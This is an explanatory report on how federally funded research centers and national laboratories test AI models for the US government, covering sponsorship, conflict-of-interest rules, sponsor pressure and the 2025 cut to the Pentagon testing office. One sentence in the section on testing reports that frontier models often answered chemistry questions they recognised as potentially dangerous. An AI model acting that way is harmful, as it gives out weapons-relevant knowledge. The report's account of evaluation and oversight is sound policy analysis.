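# Federally funded research centers and national laboratories as testers of AI for the US government

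## What FFRDCs and national laboratories are, and what testing an AI model involves

A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a private or university-run institution that a US federal agency pays for long-term technical work that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary industry can do as well. Some FFRDCs now test AI models for the government. In an early case in 2023, the White House asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to look for ways those agencies could use large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. An agency considering a commercial model needs to know whether it is fit for secret work in which a wrong answer can do harm. The vendor has a product to sell, and federal hiring rules make it hard for an agency to keep specialists who could check the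 vendor's claims. From May to September 2023, the office paid for the Mayflower Project at the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University. *Using Large Language Models in the National Security Realm*, by the institute's staff, discusses the project.

### Sponsors, operators and their neighbors

A center's sponsor is the agency that sets it up, supplies most of its money and approves its work. Its operator is the organization that runs it under contract and employs its staff. For example, the sponsor of the National Cybersecurity FFRDC is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST gave notice in April 2013 that it planned to set up the center. In September 2014, it awarded the contract to run the center to MITRE, a nonprofit corporation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National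 AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*.

Before an agency establishes an FFRDC, federal procurement rules require it to show that no existing source meets its need and that it has the expertise to review what the center produces, according to Gallo's (2026) report for Congress, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. A sponsoring agreement then sets the center's purpose and limits, the outside work it may accept and how the sponsor will review it. The first contract can run for up to five years, and after a review the sponsor can renew it for up to five more at a time. The Defense Department, which the executive branch now calls the Department of War, sponsors the Software Engineering Institute. Mayflower was therefore outside work, which the rules allow where private firms lack the capability.

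An ordinary contractor competes for each job, sees the data the job requires, and may later sell the government its own products. An FFRDC can see sensitive government files and other companies' proprietary information beyond what a normal contract would allow, but it may not compete with private firms for federal research contracts. It must also stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other work that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. At least in principle, these rules give an AI developer less reason to fear that a tester will use its secrets in a rival product.

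MITRE's centers and 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are legally FFRDCs, but they differ greatly in practice. MITRE supplies engineers, scientists and analysts who help agencies specify, choose and check complicated systems. At a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory such as Los Alamos, a contractor's employees work on a government site, often with equipment that no private firm has. The Energy Department also keeps a field office of its own employees at each of its FFRDCs to supervise daily operations. Federal employees run the one national laboratory that is not an FFRDC, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

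University-affiliated research centers are similar to FFRDCs. All 15 have sponsors inside the Defense Department, and each must belong to a university and include education in its mission. They have more freedom than FFRDCs to compete for public and private contracts, and the department oversees them less closely. A Defense sponsor must approve every piece of an FFRDC's work before it goes on contract, while a university center's sponsor oversees policy and contracts more generally. The freedom to compete makes a university center less dependent on one agency, but it also allows the center to take on more customers with a stake in a test result.

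### Where the centers came from, and how large they are

The arrangement grew out of the Second World War, when the government needed scientists for weapons work but civil-service rules made them hard to hire. Contractors could pay and recruit more freely. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began as laboratories for the atomic bomb. According to MITRE (2025), agencies still needed technical advice after the war that they couldn't find in their own ranks or in industry, and the first FFRDC followed in 1948. A federal science council introduced the name in 1967, along with criteria that included a center getting at least 70% of its funding from the federal government.

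According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*, the council's criteria also excluded organizations engaged primarily in routine quality control and testing. An organization that only ran each new AI model through a standard set of tests would probably not qualify. An FFRDC that tests AI therefore needs a wider research program around the tests.

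Today 12 agencies sponsor or co-sponsor 41 centers. The government sorts them into 26 research and development laboratories, 10 study and analysis centers, which advise on policy and strategy, and 5 systems engineering and integration centers, which help agencies design complex systems and verify that they work. MITRE runs four of the last five. The 41 centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, 98.4% of it federal money, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. The Energy Department supplied 58% of the federal money and the Defense Department just under 23%. For comparison, the government spent $49.1 billion on research and development inside its own facilities in fiscal year 2024, according to the same agency's *R&D Performance within Federal Facilities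 Totaled $49.1 Billion in FY 2024*. The survey of the centers sorts spending by funder, cost and type of research, not by subject, so it has no figure for AI testing.

Nine centers matter most for testing AI. The spending figures come from Gallo and cover every kind of federally funded research and development.

| Center | Sponsor | Operator | Spending, FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Defense Department | MITRE | $1.43 billion |
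| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | NIST | MITRE | $24 million |
| Systems and Analyses Center | Defense Department | Institute for Defense Analyses | $235 million |
| Software Engineering Institute | Defense Department | Carnegie Mellon University | $147 million |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Defense Department | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $1.36 billion |
| Lawrence Livermore | Energy Department (NNSA) | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | $2.19 billion |
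| Los Alamos | Energy Department (NNSA) | Triad National Security, LLC | $3.92 billion |
| Sandia | Energy Department (NNSA) | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC | $4.58 billion |
| Oak Ridge | Energy Department | UT-Battelle, LLC | $2.09 billion |

MITRE runs four more centers, and its *R&D Centers* lists their sponsors as the Federal Aviation Administration, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Health and Human Services, and a group of agencies centered on the Treasury. The Institute for Defense Analyses, also a nonprofit, runs two centers besides the one in the table: a computing laboratory for the Defense Department and a small science-policy institute for the National Science Foundation.

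The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories: Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Together they account for about a third of federally funded spending at FFRDCs. The NNSA matters for AI because only people with access to weapons secrets can judge whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct, and therefore dangerous.

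The size of these institutions is a poor guide to how much they know about commercial AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wants the Commerce Department to create a new FFRDC for AI. It argues that no existing center or laboratory has the broad evaluation of frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, as its main job. In its view, the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense uses, NIST's center concentrates on cybersecurity, and laboratories such as Los Alamos concentrate on AI as a tool for scientific discovery. Procurement rules require anyone proposing a new center to show such a gap, which gives the federation a reason to find one, but the centers' stated missions support its description.

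### What it means to test a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, tests both. Scale AI built it in partnership with the government and tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). When the models recognized a question as potentially dangerous, they still answered it in most cases. This second finding concerns the models' safeguards, which accuracy scores don't measure.

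Question sets are a limited way to test a model. In a 2024 white paper, the Software Engineering Institute and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued that anyone testing a model for cybersecurity work should use real and complex scenarios (Carnegie Mellon University, *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models*).

Scale's government partner was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that tests frontier models and is the AI industry's main point of contact for such testing. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so tests that require classified information are left to other parts of the government.

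Its name has changed twice. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce re-established it as CAISI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The unit's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although NIST's web page of that title, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists a recent assessment of a Chinese model under CAISI.

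In red teaming, people try to make a system fail or do harm, rather than giving it a fixed list of questions. The practice comes from the military and cybersecurity. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and three public events, finds open questions about when to use it on generative AI and who should take part. The Defense Department's AI office and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence used it on chatbots for military medicine. According to Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, the department plans to turn what the participants found into test datasets that it can reuse in later evaluations.

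Assurance is the wider process of building justified confidence that a system is fit and safe enough for a given use. A good evaluation score is only part of the evidence it requires. MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024) extends assurance to the data, software and hardware around a model and calls for periodic re-evaluation. For a chatbot that summarizes intelligence reports, assurance would include checking whether analysts trust the summaries too readily, and repeating the checks when the vendor updates the model.

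The Defense Department uses two older terms from weapons testing, which differ in who does the testing and when. In developmental testing, the program that builds or buys a system does most of the testing while the system is still in development. A drone program's engineers might run its image-recognition model on pictures they had kept out of the training data, while they can still change the model. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions, and the testers are independent of the program. Ordinary soldiers would fly the same drone in bad weather against an opponent who hides vehicles and jams signals.

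Congress created the Defense Department's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee operational testing independently of the programs under test. Whether the department still applies the office's methods to the AI it buys is disputed. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the critic Khlaaf sees signs of faster adoption without the rigorous processes that have existed since the 1980s. Khlaaf based this judgment on public information about four commercial models, not on the department's own test records.

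### Four questions about independence

Most of these institutions call themselves independent, but the word can mean several things. MITRE (2024) points out that it may not lobby, sells no products and has no owners or shareholders. These facts are good reason to trust it to resist commercial pressure, but they offer much less protection against pressure from the agency that pays for the work. MITRE's description of FFRDCs as "funded by the government but not controlled by it" therefore needs checking case by case, and it helps to ask who pays, who grants access, who may publish, and who can end the work.

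Businesses supplied $257 million of the centers' research money in fiscal 2025, less than 1%, so an AI company is seldom the main customer. The main customer is nearly always a federal agency, which may already have decided that it wants the model. As the funder, the agency also chooses the question. A panel of experts convened by the Institute for Defense Analyses held that the best sponsors set only "the what" of research and leave "the how" to the laboratory. In a test of an AI model, "the what" includes which model to test and which danger to test for, so a center can have complete freedom of method and still never be asked to run a test whose results its sponsor might not welcome.

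The developer and the government can each limit what a test covers, without altering its results, by withholding access. The developer controls the model, and if it offers only the finished product, testers cannot examine a version without its safeguards. The government controls the secret information that testers would use to check a model's most dangerous answers.

How much testers should publish is harder to judge, because some secrecy makes tests better. Scale kept DualChem's questions secret so that no model could learn them in advance. Other secrecy lacks this justification. In November 2026 the Defense Department gave the AI office behind the medical red teaming a new name, the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have since urged the office to share as much with the public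 as it did under its old name.

The sponsor decides at each renewal whether to keep the operator. Many centers have had the same operator since their founding, and one Department of Energy laboratory, Pacific Northwest, has worked under the same contract since 1964. Such long tenure gives staff some room to report bad news. AI developers' agreements with CAISI are voluntary, so a company that dislikes one result can decline the next test.

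## The conflict-of-interest rules and how far they secure independent testing

An FFRDC's claim to independence is legally based on a short passage in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules federal agencies follow when they buy goods and services. That passage, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, gives a center unusual access and imposes unusual restrictions in return.

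The access covers government employees, facilities and equipment as well as confidential data. An agency that has bought an AI model could let a center read the vendor's confidential technical documents, interview the analysts who use the model, and run it on a classified network. The passage gives a center no power over a developer that has no contract with the government, so testing a model before any purchase still requires the developer's consent.

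In return, the center must operate in the public interest "with objectivity and independence," stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, avoid competing with private firms, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. Only the sponsor has a right to that disclosure, so a vendor that suspects the tester of ties to a rival can't use this requirement to find out.

### What the 2025 rewrite changed

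In April 2025 an executive order called for simplifying the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the regulation, released new text for research contracts on July 24, according to its notice *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). The FFRDC rules moved from section 35.017 to a new subpart 35.4.

The old text is still the codified regulation, but agencies can adopt the new text through a class deviation, which formally permits them to depart from the codified rules. GSA, which handles much of the government's purchasing, approved one for this part. Nearly all agencies had adopted the rewritten texts by June 2026, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The council proposed permanent versions of the research and contractor-qualification parts on September 18, 2026, and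 took comments until October 19, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

The table compares the two, using the marked-up text in the FAR Council's *FAR Part 35* (2025).

| Subject | Codified text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity, conflicts, disclosure | The center must be objective, independent and free of organizational conflicts, and must disclose its affairs to the sponsor | The same duties, set out as a list |
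| Using privileged access to compete | It is "not the Government's intent" that centers do this | Centers "must not" do this |
| Bidding against other firms | The sponsoring agreement bars the center from answering federal requests for proposals, except to run an FFRDC | The agreement bars the center from competing for federal contracts, except to run an FFRDC |
| The operator's other businesses | The sponsor need not apply the bar to them | The bar does not apply to them |
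| Outside work | The agreement states whether the center may accept it and on what terms | The same |

The new text keeps the central duties. It tightens the rule on privileged access by turning a statement of intent into a prohibition, but it loosens the rule on operators. Under the codified text, a sponsor could extend the bar to an operator's other businesses to keep them out of the AI market. The new text exempts those businesses outright, so the sponsor would probably need some other legal ground.

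### The three kinds of organizational conflict

Section 35.017 requires a center to be free of organizational conflicts but doesn't define them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), which applies to all contractors, covers conflicts that arise from a contractor's other activities or relationships. The contracting officer, who signs for the agency, must look for conflicts early and avoid, neutralize or mitigate any serious ones before awarding the contract. The agency head can waive the rules when applying them would not serve the government's interest.

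Lawyers sort these conflicts into three kinds:

- Biased ground rules: a company helps write the requirements or the test for a purchase, and could write them to favor itself or a partner.
- Impaired objectivity: a company has to judge its own work, or the work of a firm whose success would benefit it.
- Unequal access to information: a company learns something through government work that its competitors can't learn, and could use it to win a later contract.

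The categories come from case law. In an earlier proposal, the Defense Department traced them to *Aetna Government Health Plans*, a 1995 decision by Congress's auditor on a disputed contract award. The FAR Council proposed rules in 2011 to write the categories into the regulation, but withdrew them ten years later. In December 2022 Congress ordered an update to the regulation after a public outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time, according to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*. An AI tester could get into the same position by helping a developer improve a model while advising the government on whether that model is safe.

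The 2022 law calls for updated definitions of all three kinds of conflict and for examples, according to Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*. The council responded in the Federal Register (2025) with a proposal to move the conflict rules to a new subpart 3.12. The later overhaul of the regulation left this proposal out, and the council said it would address the matter in a separate rulemaking, as Schwabe reported in *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. The rules therefore remain in subpart 9.5 in the March 2026 edition of the regulation.

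### Staff shareholdings, outside work and the operator's other business

Individual testers can also have a financial stake in the results. An engineer who owns shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a reason to hope that Google's Gemini models do well. Under federal law, federal employees can be prosecuted for taking part in official matters that affect their own finances. That law generally doesn't apply to FFRDC staff, because they work for a contractor.

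Since 2011 a separate rule in Part 3 of the regulation has covered contractor employees who help an agency buy things, for example by drafting evaluation criteria or assessing bids. Their employer must have them disclose their financial interests, including shares, and keep anyone with a conflict off the work. It must also bar them from using nonpublic information for personal gain and have each of them sign a nondisclosure agreement. Schwabe quotes these last two duties in its account of the overhaul. Wiley describes the council's proposed permanent changes to Part 3 as mainly stylistic.

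This rule applies only when there is a purchase. It would cover a center's employee who scores three vendors' models for a buying office, but it might not cover an employee who tests an unreleased model for dangerous chemical knowledge when no agency plans to buy it. In that case, any safeguard would have to come from the sponsor's contract and the center's own policy.

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Defense and Energy departments had spelled out what operators of their centers must do about employees' personal conflicts of interest. The departments of Homeland Security and of Health and Human Services also required safeguards, but in terms too general to ensure that operators applied them consistently. The 2011 rule later narrowed this difference for staff who work on purchases.

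Outside work is the most direct way for a developer's money to reach a center, and the regulation doesn't forbid it. The FAR Council lists other federal agencies, state and local governments, nonprofits and companies as possible customers. An outside agency must give the sponsor documents about competition with private industry. Each sponsoring agreement must state whether the center may work for anyone besides its sponsor and, if so, for whom and by what procedure, so a sponsor could forbid its center to take money from any AI developer or allow it. Businesses supply a small share of the centers' research money, so some sponsors do accept corporate customers.

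The operator of a center may have interests of its own. The regulation allows a university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm to run a center if the center is autonomous or an identifiably separate unit of its parent. Carnegie Mellon runs the Software Engineering Institute alongside its academic departments. The company that runs Sandia was a subsidiary of Honeywell, a manufacturer, when its contract began in 2017. The bar on competing applies to the center, not the rest of the parent, so a university's computer scientists could take a grant from a developer while the university's FFRDC tested that developer's model.

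A contracting officer who knew about the grant could still treat it as a conflict under subpart 9.5, but the disclosure duty may not bring it to the officer's attention. The regulation's section on setting up a center requires the center to disclose its affairs "as an FFRDC". On a plain reading, those words don't cover the parent's dealings with the developer. A sponsor that wants to know about those dealings needs to require their disclosure in the contract.

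### One center, three vendors and one purchase

Suppose a Defense Department office wants to buy a language model to summarize intelligence reports, and three vendors each offer one. The office asks a single FFRDC to write the benchmark, test the models and recommend one. The center avoids the most obvious form of each conflict because it sells no model and can't bid, whereas an ordinary technology contractor in the same role might be testing its own product.

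Biased ground rules can still arise when the center decides how to add up the scores. Suppose the benchmark contains short and long reports, and the models score as follows.

| Vendor | Short reports | Long reports | Total if short reports count for 70% | Total if short reports count for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 81 | 84 |
| B | 80 | 85 | 81.5 | 81 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

B wins narrowly with the first weighting and A wins with the second. Both weightings are defensible, so the center can change the winner without falsifying a score. The choice becomes a conflict if the center has a reason to prefer A, for example because A pays for one of its other projects. A subtler bias toward A would arise, without payment or intent, if the center's staff used A's model to help draft the benchmark questions and threw out those it handled badly.

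The Software Engineering Institute's 2024 white paper with OpenAI is a mild parallel. It did not concern a particular purchase, but it let one vendor help recommend how to test models for cybersecurity work. If the institute later wrote the benchmark for a purchase in which OpenAI was bidding, the other bidders could reasonably ask how much the benchmark relied on those recommendations.

The center can reduce this risk without giving up the job. It can set the weights before anyone sees a score and base them on a count of the reports that analysts read. It can show all three vendors the scoring method and sample questions and invite objections, while keeping the real questions secret. A second institution can check the questions for signs that they favor one model.

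Impaired objectivity is harder to fix. If A pays the center for other research, the center could lose a customer by giving A a bad score. The usual remedy, separating the two teams inside the center, doesn't help much because it stops them from sharing information but leaves the center's financial interest unchanged. The center would have to end its work for A, or the office would have to find another tester. That tester should run all three models, since scores from two laboratories might not be comparable.

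The same conflict can arise without vendor money. Suppose the office buys B's model, analysts complain that its summaries omit important facts, and the office asks the center what went wrong. The problem may be a poor benchmark, which the center itself wrote. An office can avoid this conflict by hiring a different institution for the review and keeping the models' raw answers so that the reviewer can score them again. This costs more, and for classified work it requires a second team with clearances.

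Unequal access to information arises because the center sees all three vendors' confidential material, which might include unreleased models, security weaknesses and prices. The center can't use any of this in a bid, but its parent might, and so might an employee who leaves to join A. Separate teams and storage work well against this kind of conflict because the danger is that information reaches the wrong people. The office can also write nondisclosure terms into the contract and exclude the parent from related purchases. If A learned from an earlier project how the center designs benchmarks, the center can explain this to B and C too.

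Now suppose that the office has promised its commanders a working system by spring, and only A can install one by then. The office would like A to win, and it could help A without asking anyone to alter a score. It could tell the center to count short reports for 80% of the total, to leave out long reports to save time, or to say only whether A's model is adequate. A careful center might object in its report, but the office would decide.

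None of the three kinds of conflict describes this situation well, because the rules concern a contractor's other activities and relationships, and the buying office is the contractor's client. Some of the remedies even make it worse. Letting the office's analysts set the weights would guard against a center that favors A, but it would give more control to an office that also favors A. Guarding against both would require weights set by someone outside the center and outside the chain of command that wants the system by spring.

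### Independence from the sponsor

MITRE argues that its centers are objective because they have no commercial conflicts of interest. Even setting aside the gaps described above, that argument works only if commercial interests are the main threat to objectivity.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, makes the best recent case that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are independent testers. It concerns Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in its FFRDCs as outside assessors. Sponsoring agreements restrict the centers' outside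 work, Liu argues, so they don't rely on developers' money and have no stake in whether a model crosses the threshold. They also have secure facilities and experience with the agencies involved.

Access to trade secrets strengthens the case for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as independent testers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between inside and outside auditors of AI. Insiders can have conflicts of interest, while outsiders may lack access to critical data. FFRDCs are meant to avoid this trade-off. Their staff don't work for the vendor but can lawfully see its confidential files. Private evaluators that depend on developers for money or access are in a weaker position.

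There is also reason to think that sponsors want honest results. An agency that fields a model which invents sources will have to deal with the consequences, so it usually cares more about having a system that works than about getting a good score. It pays for an FFRDC because it can't judge the system alone. On this view, a center that reported only good news would soon be of little use to its sponsor.

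This argument is convincing when the sponsor of a purchase has no favorite vendor. If an agency wants the best of three models, whichever that is, a center with no vendor ties has little reason to slant its findings. Even then, Liu's premise about money holds only while each sponsor keeps developers off the list of permitted customers.

The argument is weaker once the sponsoring agency has committed to a system. The analysts who will use a model want it to work, but the officials who announced it want it delivered on time, and they may have moved to other posts before its faults become clear. If those officials also commission the test, the agency's long-term interest in the truth may not protect the tester.

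On paper, the duty to act with "objectivity and independence" is broad enough to cover pressure from a sponsor. It is difficult to enforce because the sponsor receives the center's disclosures, decides what outside work it may do, and judges in its periodic review whether the center has stayed objective. The FAR Council places that judgment in the same part of the review as the center's speed of response and its familiarity with the sponsor's needs. A sponsor could sincerely mark down a center as unresponsive when it had only stood by an unfavorable test result. These rules don't assign anyone outside the sponsoring agency to check whether this has happened.

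It is also debatable whether an FFRDC counts as a third party when its sponsor uses the AI. Kim and colleagues define third-party assessors as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system. A center that only tests a vendor's finished model for its sponsor meets that definition, but one that also helped the sponsor choose the model's tasks and fit it into daily work arguably doesn't, because it would be assessing a deployment it helped plan. FFRDCs often do both kinds of work, and the regulation describes their work as integral to the sponsor's mission.

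Liu's own proposal has the same problem. Liu objects that under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for cyber capability and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. But the agency is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four centers that Liu names as suitable assessors. The centers would be checking a decision made inside their own sponsor's organization, and federal agencies would have final authority. Their review would still help with technical errors, since a second group of experts may notice a badly designed test, but it would help less if the department strongly preferred one outcome.

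There is little public evidence on how often either kind of pressure changes a center's findings. The best-known investigation concerned an industry tie held by Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who was president of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Blair sat on the board of a subcontractor for the F-22 fighter while the institute was studying the program for the government. In 2006 the Defense Department's inspector general found that Blair had violated the institute's conflict-of-interest standards by not recusing himself, but had not influenced the study's results.

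The case shows that a center can have a suitable policy and still fail to apply it to its own president. It also shows why ties to industry are easier to police than a sponsor's influence. Investigators could compare a list of board seats with a list of studies, but if a sponsor had narrowed the question before a study began, the records might show only an ordinary instruction from a client.

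## How sponsors commission, pay for and can end the work

A sponsor can give a center ordinary instructions at every stage of a study, from the first question to the decision about who may read the report. In the Defense Department, a center's primary sponsor manages it, approves its work and grades it each year, while work sponsors are the offices that request and pay for particular studies. The primary sponsor of the Systems and Analyses Center, run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, is the under secretary in charge of the department's purchases, according to *Federal Research Centers* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Pentagon testing office is one of the center's work sponsors.

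### One study from question to release

Suppose the testing office is about to oversee a test of an AI system that finds enemy vehicles in drone video, and asks the institute how many flights the test needs. Flights cost money, but a short test can miss a serious fault. If the system fails on one bad-weather flight in ten, a test with 10 such flights has a 35% chance of producing no failures. With 30, the chance falls to 4%.

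The testing office writes the question that the institute answers. If the office asks about bad weather, the institute will probably recommend about 30 flights in rain and fog. If the office asks only how many flights would show that the system works in typical conditions, the institute can answer correctly and the fault may still go undetected. The Department of Defense's rules for its centers, *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), let them do some independent research. That research must stay within their agreements and maintain skills the department wants, so a center can't count on it to answer a question that a sponsor left out.

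The primary sponsor then decides whether the study fits the center's purpose and how it ranks against other requests. Here, the official who oversees purchases would make those decisions about a study that might delay a purchase.

Even an approved study must fit within a yearly limit on labor. Congress sets this limit for Defense centers in staff-years, each equal to 1,810 hours of paid technical work. Three analysts who spent eight months on the flight question would use two staff-years. The cap is 6,053 staff-years, of which the study and analysis centers get 1,148, according to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*. Five centers share those 1,148 staff-years, and intelligence programs have separate limits.

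Sponsors ask for far more work than the cap on staff-years allows, so an office with money may still find no staff-years left. The primary sponsor has to turn down or postpone some work every year for ordinary reasons, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a particular study was refused because it ranked low or because somebody didn't want it done.

If the study gets its staff-years, the testing office places an order for it. The institute works for the department under a $1.4 billion contract that runs to June 2029, according to GovConWire's *IDA Books $1.4B DOD Research and Test Support Services Contract*. This indefinite-delivery contract sets general terms and a maximum value, but work and money come through separate task orders, so the institute is not guaranteed the full amount. An order for the flight study would set the question, deadline and budget, and a tight budget could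 rule out some analysis from the start.

The Aerospace Corporation, which runs an FFRDC for the Air Force, receives its projects through one yearly change to its contract, according to GAO's *Information on Aerospace Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC)*. The contract covers Aerospace's costs and pays a fixed fee, which helps independence because an unwelcome finding doesn't reduce it. Such a finding could still affect the next year's projects.

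The institute's analysts now need the drone's earlier test results, the vendor's technical documents and time with the people who fly it. Department policy is to give centers such access "to the maximum extent practicable." A program manager could follow that policy and still delay access by saying the operators are busy until autumn or the vendor's files need sorting first. If the test starts before the analysts finish, their recommendation will come too late to affect it.

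The sponsor usually sees a draft, and its comments can improve the report, for example if the analysts didn't know that the Army had replaced the drone's camera. The sponsor can also ask the analysts to soften the wording or cut a paragraph. The center's duty of objectivity gives its staff grounds to refuse, but they can't make the sponsor act on the report. Department policy forbids using a center's staff for inherently governmental functions, so officials make the final decision and could still choose 10 flights.

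The center then submits its results to the department, which makes federally funded scientific research public "as appropriate," so the institute could do a careful flight study and have no say over whether Congress or the public reads it. GAO has more control over its reports. When it audited the testing office in 2026, it sent the department a draft, incorporated the technical comments it thought appropriate, and published the report itself.

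The government can also stop the study at any point. Federal contracts normally let an agency end work for its own convenience, without claiming the contractor did anything wrong.

### The review before renewal

Dropping a whole center takes much longer. Before extending an agreement, the sponsor must carry out a comprehensive review of its use of the center and its continuing need for it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Reviewing FFRDC's* (2026) requires the head of the agency to make the final decision based on that review. A sponsor that wants to withdraw must tell the center's other government customers and give them the chance to take over the sponsorship. In the Defense Department, the under secretary for research and engineering approves the results of each review.

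This procedure gives a center some protection from an official who dislikes one of its reports. The official would need a documented case against the center, and another agency could take the center on. It doesn't protect individual studies, because the review covers the whole center and may happen only once every five years.

GAO examined these reviews in 2022. At the time, the department sponsored 10 centers under 11 contracts, all awarded without competition, and had committed about $2.6 billion to them in fiscal 2021. GAO found that the department had analyzed alternative sources before awarding the contracts, but some industry representatives argued that other organizations could provide similar support. Gallo lists noncompetitive awards and the quality of agency oversight among the issues that have interested Congress.

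GAO was more critical of oversight between reviews. Primary sponsors grade their centers every year, but department policy didn't expressly require them to send those grades to the under secretary for research. The under secretary's staff said they could collect the technical results of the centers' research each year but met resistance when they asked for more, such as spending on individual projects. GAO recommended that the next version of the policy require sponsors to report on performance every year, and the department agreed.

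Project spending data is one of the few records that could show a sponsor underfunding an inconvenient study. If the under secretary's own staff have trouble getting it, outsiders have little chance. GAO examined how the department justified its contracts and whether it tracked performance, but not whether sponsors influence findings, so its report doesn't show whether the reviews would catch a sponsor pressuring a center.

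Long tenure makes it safer for an operator to report bad news, but also to do mediocre work. The sponsor may not notice mediocre work in a field such as AI, where it hired the center for expertise it lacks.

For the Energy Department's laboratories, a separate rule on management and operating contracts also requires a review at least every five years. According to SamSearch's *Award, renewal, and extension*, the rule acknowledges that the government may have little ability to replace such a contractor. It also directs contracting officers to secure broad rights for the government to take part in technical and managerial decisions where necessary. A laboratory's operator may therefore be less likely to be replaced than the institute is, while the laboratory's sponsor has more say in how the operator does its work.

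### The order to cut the Pentagon testing office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered immediate cuts to the testing office in a memorandum titled *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). The office could keep 30 civilian staff, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. The other civilians would get layoff notices within seven days. All senior executives went on leave immediately, and Hegseth appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties.

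The memo also told the under secretary for acquisition to have contracting officers end all contractor support to the office within seven days. After 60 days the office could request contractors again, subject to the deputy secretary's review. The under secretary heads the institute's primary sponsor, so the official responsible for the institute's long-term health had to help end its work.

Contractors had done much of the testing office's analysis. The office had spent a large part of its money on the institute, MITRE and other outside organizations, and had 100 to 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). The contractors helped the office judge whether a test had the right design, whether the testers had followed it, and whether the data supported the conclusions.

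Norton Schwartz, the institute's president and a retired general, told staff in a letter that the institute had received a notice in early June "terminating all IDA tasks" for the testing office. He wrote that it couldn't keep its current staff without the money, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The institute's leaders had sensed trouble for months but thought this outcome unlikely. A spokesman confirmed that they had decided to shrink the workforce, though they hadn't yet dismissed anyone. CBS could not find out how many people would lose their jobs or which programs they worked on.

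GAO published its audit of the reorganization in June 2026. The table gives the number of authorized civilian positions in the testing office, from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
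| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two-thirds of these positions and later regained about a quarter of those it lost. GAO's briefing slides start from a higher number, 126 positions with 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). On that count, the order cut about three-quarters.

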